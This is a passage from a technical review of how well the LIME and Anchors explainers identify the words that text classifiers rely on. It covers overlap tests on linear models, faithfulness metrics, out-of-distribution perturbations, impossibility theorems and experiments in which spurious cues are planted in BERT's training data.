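| LIME, overlap | 0.96 ± 0.17 | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.94 ± 0.23 |
| Anchors, overlap | 0.67 ± 0.44 | 0.29 ± 0.43 | 0.22 ± 0.35 |
| LIME, seconds per review | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.73 ± 0.44 |
| Anchors, seconds per review | 0.19 ± 0.27 | 3.83 ± 13.95 | 33.87 ± 165.08 |

If scores between 0 and 1 average 0.95, their standard deviation (the number after the ± sign) can be at most 0.22, and it reaches that only if every review's score is exactly 0 or 1. LIME's standard deviation on Yelp is 0.22. For Anchors on Yelp, the maximum is 0.45 and the actual standard deviation is 0.43. Nearly all the scores must therefore have been close to 0 or 1, probably because most anchors consisted of one word, which either matches the model's top word or doesn't.

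If so, LIME's 0.95 mostly means that its top word was the model's top word in about 95% of the reviews. That is a good result, but it is little evidence of how well LIME would find a spurious cue in fifth place. Anchors named the model's top word in fewer than a third of the Yelp reviews. A word picked at random would match in about one review in a hundred, so Anchors does much better than chance, but it doesn't reliably find the word that contributes most.

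Anchors was also slow on long texts. It took a mean of 34 seconds per IMDB review, with a standard deviation of 165 seconds, which implies that at least some reviews took more than three minutes each. The classifier was a logistic regression, which returns a prediction almost instantly. Anchors needs a great many predictions, and a language model takes far longer to make each one.

Lopardo and Garreau also ran both methods on small decision trees that they wrote by hand. One tree labels a review positive if it contains "not" and "bad", or "very" and "good". On a review with all four words, LIME gives the four equal weight, however often "very" occurs. The anchor does depend on that count: if each word occurs once, the shortest anchor is one of the two pairs, but if "very" occurs four times, {good} is enough, with a precision of 0.953. The anchor then shows only one of the four words that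 the tree uses. The precision is this high because, with "good" kept, the label changes only if Anchors removes all four occurrences of "very" and at least one of "not" and "bad".

LIME and Anchors agree when one word has a much larger weight than the others. When "good" has a weight of 10 and all other words have small random weights, both methods put "good" first, and LIME also gives the other words small coefficients.

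### Confident predictions have many anchors

Lopardo and colleagues tested Anchors separately against the ranking their theorem predicts, which orders words by weight times IDF, without the word's count. They trained logistic regressions with accuracies between 85% and 88% on the same three kinds of review and ran the default code ten times on each positive prediction.

| Reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
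|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The scores in the top row are a little higher than the 0.67, 0.29 and 0.22 that Anchors got when the ranking included counts. The difference is smallest for restaurant reviews, where words seldom repeat, which fits the theorem. But each study trained its own models, so the comparison is not controlled.

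The rise from the top row to the bottom is much larger. Lopardo and colleagues attribute it to a step that the default code skips, which is choosing the most precise of the shortest rules. When the classifier is confident, many short rules reach the threshold, and the default code returns one of them largely by chance.

Suppose a review has eight positive words that each contribute between 0.95 and 1.05 to the total and two negative words that each contribute −1. The intercept is −0.5, so the total is about 5.5 and the probability is 0.996. With no word fixed, 94.5% of the copies stay positive, just short of the threshold. Fixing any one of the eight positive words raises the precision to 98%. The review therefore has eight one-word anchors, but only one is the model's top word. If the code picks among them at random, the average overlap is 0.125.

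With the same weights but a lower intercept of −5.5, the total is about 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. Fixing seven of the eight positive words gives a precision of only 87.5%, so the anchor has to contain all eight. These are also the model's top eight words, so the overlap is 1.

In this example, the model relies on the same words to the same degree in both cases, but the anchor includes one of them in the first case and all of them in the second. An auditor who wants to use Anchors on a linear classifier should therefore look at uncertain predictions first. Part of the rise in the table may occur only because longer lists drawn from a limited stock of positive words necessarily share more of them.

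Confidence doesn't fully explain the low overlap. Even among the least certain IMDB reviews, the overlap was only 0.59 under the ranking most favourable to Anchors. The approximate search probably explains some of the rest, since it differs more from the exhaustive version on long texts.

### What counts as an important word

Both overlap tests require a ranking of the model's words, and the same weights can produce several rankings. The table shows an invented film review with four words that affect the model's prediction. With the intercept of −2.2 included, the total is 2.0, which gives a 0.88 probability that the review is positive.

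| Word | Count | Weight | Weight × IDF | Weight × TF-IDF | Change in probability if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.38 |
| masterful | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.50 |
| funny | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | −0.55 |
| but | 3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 | +0.11 |

Each of the four words is the most important by some reasonable standard. "Great" has the largest weight, "masterful" ranks first once IDF is included, and "but" makes the largest contribution in absolute terms. Deleting "funny" changes the probability most. Deleting "but" changes it least, because the probability is already 0.88 and has little room to rise.

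Some benchmarks treat the weights alone as the correct explanation. In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) criticise OpenXAI, a collection of tests for explainers, for doing this with logistic regression. They object that the weights are the same for every input, while a local explanation concerns one input. In their example, a model gives two features equal weights of 0.422, but the input has a value of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so only the first contributes to the prediction. They object similarly to *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2020), which generates artificial classifiers whose design determines the correct explanation. For a linear rule, this method also gives the same explanation for every input.

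Rahnama and colleagues prefer weight times feature value, which for text is weight times TF-IDF. This seems the right choice for an auditor examining one text. Unless the TF-IDF values are normalised, this product is exactly how much the total would change if every occurrence of the word were removed.

The remaining choice is between the total and the probability. For a logistic regression, the total is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the other's. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a bad outcome. One feature has a coefficient of 1.61, so raising it by one unit multiplies the odds by five. That increase takes Alice's risk from 0.10 to 0.36 and Bob's from 0.25 to 0.63. If the model labels anyone at 0.5 or above "high-risk", Bob's label changes but Alice's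 does not.

A spurious cue can add the same amount to the classifier's total for two reviews but get a much smaller LIME coefficient in the review the classifier is surer about, because LIME normally receives probabilities rather than totals. A small coefficient in a confident prediction is therefore weak evidence that the cue has little influence on the total.

In an earlier version of their study, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), Rahnama and colleagues argue that although infinitely many sums of features could produce the same score, the model itself uses only one, the sum of the terms of the log-odds. This argument is convincing once the weights are fixed. But *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that even a purely additive model has no unique additive explanation if its components are correlated. For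 instance, if "Posting" and "Host" always occur together, a classifier can put the weight on either word or split it between them and make identical predictions on all the data. An explainer could then correctly report a large weight for "Posting" and none for "Host", but removing "Posting" from the training data would only move the weight to "Host".

### The best explainer depends on the yardstick

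Rahnama and colleagues measured how much such choices matter, using 40 tabular datasets instead of texts. They tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. Local permutation importance replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. For classifiers, Rahnama and colleagues gave the explainers the log-odds instead of the probability, which makes the output of a logistic regression exactly linear in the features.

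Rahnama and colleagues scored the explainers by rank correlation, which is 1 if the explainer ranks the features in the same order as the model, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. For linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, LIME averaged 0.885 and SHAP 0.92, which the researchers count as a pass. For logistic regression, LIME averaged 0.258 and SHAP 0.212, a clear failure. LIME's score ranged from −0.257 on an insurance dataset to 0.918 on a dataset about banknotes.

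This is puzzling, because the log-odds of a logistic regression are as linear as the output of a linear regression. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that the classifiers' decision boundaries may be more complex, but that can't be the reason if the explainers received the log-odds. The data are a more likely cause. The scores for logistic regression fell as the number of categorical features rose, and they also depended on how the researchers scaled the features. LIME's score dropped from 0.258 to 0.165 under a different scaling, although the classifiers' accuracy hardly changed.

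Scaling matters because the ground truth is weight times value, and scaling determines which value counts as zero. If scaling sets the average to zero, a feature with an average value gets no importance, whatever its weight. Text doesn't have this problem, since a count of zero means the word is absent. So LIME's failure on tables is not strong evidence against it on text, where Lopardo and Garreau found high scores for the same kind of model. LIME scored 0.856 on Spambase, the dataset closest to text, which consists mostly of word and character frequencies in emails.

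The choice of similarity measure turned out to matter as well. These are the averages for logistic regression:

| Similarity measure | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Cosine | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.253 |
| Euclidean | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.484 |

Each explainer ranks first on one measure. In the 2021 version, which used the same 20 classification datasets, permutation importance had the highest rank correlation (0.55), followed by LIME (0.50) and SHAP (0.40). The differences between explainers are too unstable to be a good basis for choosing one.

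Rahnama and colleagues favour rank correlation, but acknowledge that it works less well when a dataset has many unimportant features, because their order is more or less random. Long reviews have this problem, since they contain a few strong words and a hundred weak ones. For finding cues, an overlap score on the top ten words would be more useful than a correlation over all the words in the review or a comparison that usually covers only one word.

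### Whether the overlap score is fair to Anchors

The overlap score treats an anchor as a list of the most important words, though Lopardo and Garreau point out that anchors were never meant to be one. In the example with eight positive words, Anchors returns a correct rule with 98% precision every time, but its average overlap is 0.125. Rahnama and colleagues advise against applying their method to explanations that aren't additive, and leave rules such as anchors to future work.

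The short lists also help LIME. Most anchors seem to have been one word long, so LIME usually had to find only the strongest word, which is the easiest to find. Its score would probably be lower on ten-word lists, because lower-ranked words tend to have similar contributions and a little sampling noise can reorder them.

A test of what Anchors is designed to do would measure precision on new perturbed copies of the text. LIME might also do well on this test, at least for linear models, because fixing the words with the largest positive contributions is close to the best way to keep a linear classifier's label the same. LIME's top positive words would therefore often make a good anchor.

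On the IMDB reviews, an auditor who read each anchor as a list of the words the model relies on most, which is a natural reading, would have missed the model's strongest word in most cases. The low scores show the effect of reading anchors this way, not that Anchors works incorrectly.

### A linear surrogate on a linear model

LIME's high scores need a similar qualification, because they don't show how well LIME explains a model whose form differs from its surrogate's. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and LIME's surrogate already has the same form as a linear text classifier. Sampling noise and LIME's settings can still cause errors, but the scores of 0.94 to 0.96 show that these errors rarely change the top word.

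The advantage extends somewhat beyond linear models. By default, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so its samples never include intermediate counts. As long as a classifier adds up a separate effect for each word, independent of the other words, the surrogate can fit it exactly, even if the fifth "great" counts for less than the first.

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested explainers on models that add up separate terms, where each term can be a curve or involve several features. For tables of numbers, they regard raw regression coefficients as the wrong ground truth for LIME and SHAP, because LIME standardises the features before fitting its surrogate and SHAP reports differences from an average. They therefore first converted all explanations into the same units, since a correct explanation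 can otherwise look wrong.

Carmichael and Scheirer then measured the cosine distance between each explanation and the truth, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. On three real tabular datasets, LIME's distance was between 0.71 and 0.95 for models built from smooth curves and between 0.06 and 0.19 for additive neural networks. SHAP's was never above 0.003. In 2,000 artificial models, all the explainers made larger errors as the number of features and interactions grew. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no", and add that typical neural networks contain more interactions than the models they tested.

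These errors don't carry over directly to text, where LIME has no curve to approximate. But words in a review, such as "not" and "bad", can interact as features in a table do. Carmichael and Scheirer score such cases leniently. If the model has a joint term for two features, they add the explainer's two numbers and compare the sum with that term. An explainer can therefore score well on "not bad" if its numbers for the two words add up to the right total, without showing that the words have this effect only in combination.

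The best evidence that LIME can identify the words a nonlinear model uses comes from decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues found recall above 90% on trees, and Lopardo and Garreau found that LIME gives weight to every word in their hand-written rules. But these models ignore word order, and the trees in the recall test used at most ten words per review, while a neural language model can use word order and many more words.

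## What changes when the classifier is a neural network

LIME and Anchors only have to describe a neural network's behaviour near one text. A smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so the network may behave much like a linear classifier there. If it does, the results on linear classifiers carry over. This is the best argument for trusting LIME and Anchors on neural models, and it has some experimental support. But both methods use texts quite far from the original, and a language model can combine words in ways that a linear classifier can't.

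### Anchors and the gradient

Lopardo and colleagues tested this argument on Anchors. Their theorem for linear classifiers predicts that Anchors picks words in order of weight times IDF. A neural network has no word weights, so they used its gradient, which measures how fast the output rises as a word's TF-IDF value increases. They trained simple feed-forward networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers on the same three collections of reviews, and each network was about 90% accurate. They then repeated their logistic regression test, comparing each anchor with the words that had the highest gradient times IDF. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity.

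| Network | Reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | All positive predictions | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 layers | Probability below 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 10 layers | All positive predictions | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 layers | Probability below 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 20 layers | All positive predictions | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 20 layers | Probability below 0.85 | – | 0.81 | 0.69 |

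Logistic regression scored 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32 in the same test, so the networks did about as well on short reviews and better on long ones. This is a little surprising, because the networks are often extremely confident, and confidence makes the choice of anchor more random. The result doesn't seem to depend on the UNK placeholder. When Lopardo and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps instead, testing the 3-layer network on 50 restaurant reviews, the similarity was 0.83, although the search took ten times as long. They conjecture that the gradient predicts the anchors of any differentiable classifier, which would include language models.

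The experiment is weaker evidence about language models than it looks, because the networks take TF-IDF vectors as input, and these ignore word order. "Not bad, just good" and "not good, just bad" produce the same vector. The networks can still learn that two words matter in combination, but doing so would have improved accuracy little, since logistic regression was nearly as accurate on these reviews.

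The gradient is itself an explanation, not ground truth, so high similarity only means that two explanations agree. The gradient can be zero for a word that the network depends on entirely. Suppose part of a network switches on when a cue occurs once and doesn't respond to further occurrences. If the cue occurs three times, a slight change in its TF-IDF value has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but deleting all three occurrences would change the prediction.

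The argument also has a gap, because a straight line is a good approximation for small changes, but a typical copy in either method has lost about half of its words. Whether a network is roughly linear over that whole range has to be tested, and the answer may differ between networks.

### Words that matter only in combination

Some simple rules show what goes wrong when it isn't. Assume that the explainer keeps each word with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and that LIME weights all copies equally. A word's LIME coefficient is then the average output when the word is present minus the average output when it is absent. Take a text that contains the words a and b, along with others that the model ignores:

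| Model's output | LIME coefficient of a and of b | Share of variance the surrogate explains | Shortest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for a plus 0.5 for b | 0.5 each | 100% | Depends on the cut-off |
| 1 if both are present, otherwise 0 | 0.5 each | 67% | a, b |
| 1 if at least one is present, otherwise 0 | 0.5 each | 67% | a or b |
| 1 if both are present or both absent, otherwise 0 | 0 each | 0% | a, b |

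In the second row, the output is 1 in half of the copies that contain a and in none of the copies that lack it, so the coefficient of a is 0.5. Two independent cues would produce the same coefficients. But removing a from the original text would halve the output in the first row, reduce it to zero in the second, and change nothing in the third. An auditor who wants to know the effect of removing the cue can't use the coefficients to distinguish these cases.

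LIME does worse on the last row, where it gives a and b coefficients of zero even though they are the only words that affect the output. If a is present, the output is 1 when b is present and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if a is absent, so a's coefficient is zero. The same is true of b. Negation can behave like this. In a favourable review that includes "not bad", removing "not" leaves "bad", removing "bad" leaves a "not" that may negate something else, and removing both leaves a favourable review.

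The exact zero depends on keeping each word half the time. LIME's default proximity weights favour copies that have lost few words, and with these weights the coefficients of a and b are about 0.26 for a long text. The pair would probably show up, but with coefficients less than half as large as under the "both present" rule (about 0.63). The surrogate's poor fit is another warning, if the auditor checks it.

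For the last row, an exhaustive version of Anchors correctly returns {a, b}, because each word alone has a precision of 0.5 and the pair has a precision of 1. The default code builds its rule one word at a time, and at the first step a and b look no better than any ignored word. It therefore adds words more or less at random until it picks a or b, and then finds the other at the next step. In a text of 20 words, the anchor would contain six irrelevant words on average, as well as a and b. The published algorithm keeps ten candidates at each step, which helps with short texts. At least one of the two words is among the ten kept after the first step with a probability of 76% if the text has 20 words, but only 19% if it has 100.

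On linear classifiers, LIME found the important words far more reliably than Anchors did. Here, an exhaustive search for anchors finds both words, while LIME, under the coin-flip assumption, finds neither. How the two methods rank on linear models therefore does not predict how they rank on models with interactions. Tests on linear classifiers could not have revealed this, because no linear classifier can represent the rule in the last row.

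Tests on linear classifiers would also miss a difference between Anchors and another explainer, FRED. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) introduced FRED in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*. It looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the average prediction by a given share, 15% by default. They prove that on linear classifiers FRED selects words in the same order as Anchors, by weight times IDF. But when a model requires several words to be present, FRED returns only the one that occurs least often, since removing that word is enough to break the rule. Anchors returns all of them, unless one occurs very often. Each answer is correct by its method's own definition, but the difference would matter to an auditor if a spurious cue consisted of two words that look harmless separately. Researchers have planted multi-word cues in neural classifiers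 to see what explainers return.

### Deleted words are unfamiliar input

Deleting a word still leaves a TF-IDF classifier with a normal input, because the word's count becomes zero, which is the count of nearly every vocabulary word in every training text. A language model has learned from whole sentences, but if LIME removes seven words from the film review quoted earlier, the model may receive "visually but opaque emotionally exercise style". Its output then reflects both the missing words and the strangeness of the remaining text.

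Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this usual objection incomplete. They argue that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt that removing the words caused the output to change. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from data, but the model's response to input unlike anything in its training depends heavily on other things, such as its random initial weights.

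They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. The explainer replaces a word with BERT's mask placeholder and measures the word's importance as the change in output. But the placeholder never occurs in the sentiment data, so the model can't learn what to predict for it. Suppose the model gives "good" a score of 0.9. If the placeholder scores 0.3, the importance of "good" is 0.6. If training with another random seed gives the placeholder a score of 0.7, the importance falls to 0.2, even though the two models may treat every real word identically.

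Hase and colleagues also measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two datasets, SNLI and SST-2, with ten random seeds each. The task in SNLI is to judge how two sentences are logically related, and SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews. They then removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the word pieces in five ways. Since the missing information was the same each time, they attribute the differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered text was.

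The models performed best with the mask placeholder and with a setting that stops the network from attending to the removed pieces. RoBERTa lost up to 4.7 percentage points more on SST-2 when the pieces were cut out of the text, which is what LIME usually does. Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses and averaging the predictions was often more than ten points worse than the best method. Unfamiliar input may not explain that last result, though, because a fluent guess can also add misleading content.

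As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on texts with missing words. For each training text, they add a copy with most of the words removed and keep the label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. Developers can do this if they plan ahead, but it is usually not an option for an outside auditor. If the auditor retrained a copy of the model, the explanations would describe the copy, which may rely on different cues.

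Another remedy is to make the perturbed texts fluent. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps some words of the original fixed and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in the rest. The new words are meant to preserve the label in half of the copies and change it in the other half. On three datasets classified by BERT, the method agreed better than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked as important, using only 20 copies per text. On film-review sentences it scored 0.681, 34% higher than LIME, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

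However, this tests plausibility, so a method that correctly reported a cue like "Posting" would lose points. Mihaila and colleagues also tested only texts that BERT had classified correctly, and their method preferentially masks words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words. Expectations about which words are sensible therefore affect the explanation before the classifier is run on any masked copies.

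### Scores without known weights

A neural model has no word weights to compare explanations against, so researchers usually score explanations by removing words again. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it sees only the words in the explanation, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are missing from the text, so a high value is good. Hase and colleagues compared LIME and Anchors on BERT, reporting both scores in percentage points. They also tested random search, a crude method that tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. Each method could run the model the same number of times, typically 1,000 per explanation.

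| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Anchors | Random search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Anchors | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | 11.9 | −1.5 | 82.2 | 55.7 | 87.4 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | 12.0 | −0.6 | 52.0 | 29.9 | 55.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | 7.1 | −17.1 | 47.6 | 25.0 | 42.8 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | 6.2 | −1.5 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 32.5 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | 5.4 | −7.4 | 39.8 | 24.5 | 35.3 |

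LIME scores better than Anchors in nine of the ten comparisons. Anchors does badly on sufficiency even though an anchor is supposed to be a sufficient condition. This may be because an anchor only has to hold when about half of the other words are removed, while this test removes between 50% and 95% of the text. The budget may also have been too small for both methods, since LIME uses 5,000 altered copies of a text by default.

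Random search beats LIME on sufficiency in every row, but it optimises the score directly and LIME doesn't, so this doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful. The result does raise doubts about the score. A negative sufficiency means the model is more confident when given a few scattered words than when given the full text. With LIME's words on Evidence Inference, a dataset about medical trials, it is 16 points more confident. This confidence may reflect how the model handles fragments more than why it made its original prediction.

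Results from models trained on texts with missing words support this suspicion. On SNLI, LIME's sufficiency score (lower is better) rose from 20.0 on the ordinary model to 27.1 on the model trained this way, and that of Anchors rose from 11.9 to 31.0. Anchors was clearly better than LIME on the ordinary model but slightly worse on the other. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make these scores easier to optimise, because more sets of words push the model's confidence to one extreme or the other.

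El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, tested LIME, Anchors and SHAP on eight sentiment models: five transformers (the family that includes BERT), two convolutional networks and one recurrent network. They trained the models on IMDB reviews and generated explanations for 1,973 sentences from another collection of film reviews. They then gave each model only the words in the explanation and measured its accuracy.

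The models were 88% to 94% accurate on LIME's words, 69% to 89% on SHAP's, and 55% to 82% on those from Anchors, which came last for six of the eight models. El Zini and colleagues take this as evidence that LIME is the most faithful of the three. But seven of the eight models were more accurate on LIME's words than they ordinarily were on IMDB reviews. The least accurate convolutional network rose from 71% to 88%. The comparison mixes two collections of reviews, so part of the rise may come from the data. If the rest is real, it is evidence against LIME, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should contain the words that caused it, and a model given only those words should make the same mistake. Agreement with the model's original predictions would have been a better measure than accuracy.

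Anchors agreed best with the words that people had picked as reasons for the sentiment. But for about half of the sentences, there was no word that all the annotators had picked, so human choices are an unreliable standard even for plausibility.

In the FRED experiments, Lopardo and colleagues ran LIME and Anchors on RoBERTa with explanations of almost equal length, and the gap between the two methods nearly disappeared. On restaurant reviews, removing the words LIME chose lowered the model's confidence by 0.53 on average, compared with 0.54 for Anchors. On IMDB reviews the figures were 0.22 and 0.23, although LIME did better there on sufficiency (0.35 against 0.46, where lower is better). These measures differ from the overlap scores used for logistic regression, but we can't safely assume that LIME's large lead on logistic regression carries over to RoBERTa.

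The spread of these scores is also evidence about whether the network is roughly linear. On restaurant reviews the standard deviation was about 0.5, close to the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1. Removing the words must therefore have eliminated nearly all of RoBERTa's confidence on about half of the reviews and hardly affected it on the others. This would be unexpected from a model that responds gradually to each missing word, though a very confident logistic regression could also behave this way. By contrast, removing the 29% of the text that LIME had picked in IMDB reviews lowered the confidence of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by only 0.02.

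### What an anchor's precision refers to

Each anchor comes with a quality score, its precision, and for some small networks researchers can check it almost exactly. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, using binarised networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. Such a network can be rewritten as a logical formula, so a program can estimate, with a known margin of error, how many of all possible inputs satisfy the anchor and get the prediction it explains. Dividing that count by the number of inputs that satisfy the anchor gives its precision over all possible inputs.

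Narodytska and colleagues trained networks on three datasets, on income, loans and reoffending, and computed anchors for 300 inputs from each. Anchors estimated the average precision at over 0.99. The precision the researchers calculated by counting inputs was lower by an average of 0.34 for income, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.13 for loans. When they counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the anchor, the gaps shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08 respectively.

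The study concludes that the reported precision is often unrealistically high. That seems too harsh on the estimates, because the two numbers measure different things. For tabular data, Anchors fills in the other features with values from real rows, so common combinations count for more. The logical count treats every combination equally, including ones that never occur. But the study shows how much a precision of 0.99 can depend on the choice of perturbed inputs, even for a network with about 25 neurons per layer.

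The text version of Anchors perturbs an input by replacing random words with UNK. Nobody writes text like this, so when the classifier is a language model, an anchor's reported precision may be quite different from its precision on real reviews that contain the same words.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some theorems seem to settle the matter by showing that common explainers can't identify spurious features in neural networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved the best-known result of this kind. It applies to methods with two properties:

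- *Completeness.* The scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline.
- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and under mild conditions so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The theorem shows that, for these methods, there is no reliable way to infer from a feature's score whether small changes in the feature affect the output. For any such inference, the worst-case probability of correctly flagging a feature that matters (sensitivity) and the worst-case probability of correctly clearing one that doesn't (specificity) add up to at most 1, which is no better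 than a coin flip.

The proof can be illustrated with two single-feature models that both output 0.9 at the input in question. Near this input, one model is flat and the other is steep. Farther away, each model can be adjusted until its average output over the baseline is 0.4. By completeness, the feature then gets a score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 in both models, so the score doesn't reveal which of them responds to small changes. This construction works for any class of models flexible enough to include such functions, including ordinary neural networks.

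The theorem does not cover LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues list among the methods that lack these properties. Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations, but that is a different kind of linearity. The theorem also does not cover Anchors, which returns a rule rather than a score for each feature. In addition, the theorem assumes features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word feature has only two, present or absent. The theorem therefore does not prove that LIME or Anchors must miss spurious words. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different question and proves that a ranking of strongly correlated features cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once.

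LIME is not guaranteed to work just because the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether explainers could be used to identify which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The researchers suggest that the networks trained on tabular data may have learned quite simple functions. None of the experiments used text, and their version of LIME adds random noise to numbers instead of deleting words.

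Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. A feature matters here if changing it by at most δ can move the output by at least ε. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, testing n random changes detects such a feature with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, with no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the model are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 runs. With text, the direct approach is to edit a word and run the classifier again, which takes little computation once an auditor has a particular word in mind.

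## Tests with cues planted in neural text classifiers

Scores based on removing words can't settle whether LIME has found what a language model relies on, because they also reflect how the model handles fragments of text. Experimenters can instead plant a spurious cue in the training data, check that the trained model relies on it, and see whether the explainer ranks the cue at the top. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran the test of this kind closest to the auditor's problem. It covers LIME but not Anchors, and its two models are now old. One is the base version of BERT, which has 109 million parameters. The other is an LSTM, an earlier type of network that reads a text one word after another, and it has about 5 million.

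### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

Bastings and colleagues use invented tokens that don't occur in the original data, so nothing else in the data can affect what the tokens mean. They build three types of cue from them. If we call the tokens A, B and C, the types are:

- *Single token.* A text with A is negative and a text with B is positive.
- *Token in context.* A and B determine the label in the same way, but only if C is also in the text.
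- *Ordered pair.* The text contains both A and B. It is negative if A comes first and positive if B comes first.

The two-token types imitate cues that real classifiers learn. For instance, when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT models trained on IMDB reviews rely mostly on the rating. The "3" means nothing by itself, and the order of the words matters.

The procedure for each cue is as follows:

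1. Draw a text at random from the dataset, insert the cue at random positions, and give the text the label that the cue dictates, whatever its original label was.
2. Add enough of these texts to make the training set 20% larger, so that one text in six has the cue.
3. For the two-token cues, also insert one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that neither token predicts the label alone.
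4. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
5. Test both models on new texts that all contain the cue.

In the last step, a model can score near 100% only by following the cue even when the rest of the text contradicts it. Across the nine combinations of cue and dataset, BERT's lowest score was 99.7%, while the models trained on the original data scored 50% every time. On ordinary test texts, the planted cues lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so the usual check on held-out texts would not have revealed them.

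The check is weaker for the token in context. Every text in the cue-only test contains both tokens, so a model that used A or B and ignored C would also score 100%. The ordinary texts with only one token should discourage this during training, but the check doesn't establish that the model depends on both. The ordered pair doesn't have this problem, because every text contains both A and B and only their order differs.

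### LIME's results on BERT

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets: SST2, whose film-review sentences average about 20 tokens; IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long; and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. For a cue of k tokens, their main score is precision at k, the share of LIME's top k tokens that belong to the cue, averaged over texts. They also report the mean rank, or how far down LIME's list one has to read to find the whole cue. The best possible rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

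The table shows the precision for BERT, with the mean rank in brackets, when LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text and replaced words with UNK.

| Cue | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.98 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (1) |
| Token in context | 0.88 (7) | 0.77 (97) | 0.59 (77) |
| Ordered pair | 0.77 (5) | 0.71 (56) | 0.78 (21) |

LIME almost always ranked a single-token cue first, whereas a random ranking would have done so in at most 6% of the SST2 sentences. This result is the best evidence in LIME's favour on a language model, much stronger than agreement with human annotators or a good score on word-removal tests.

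The results are mixed when the cue is a pair of tokens. A precision of 0.59 means that LIME's top two tokens were both cue tokens in at most 59% of the Toxicity comments. If LIME found at least one of the cue tokens in every comment, it found both in 18% of them.

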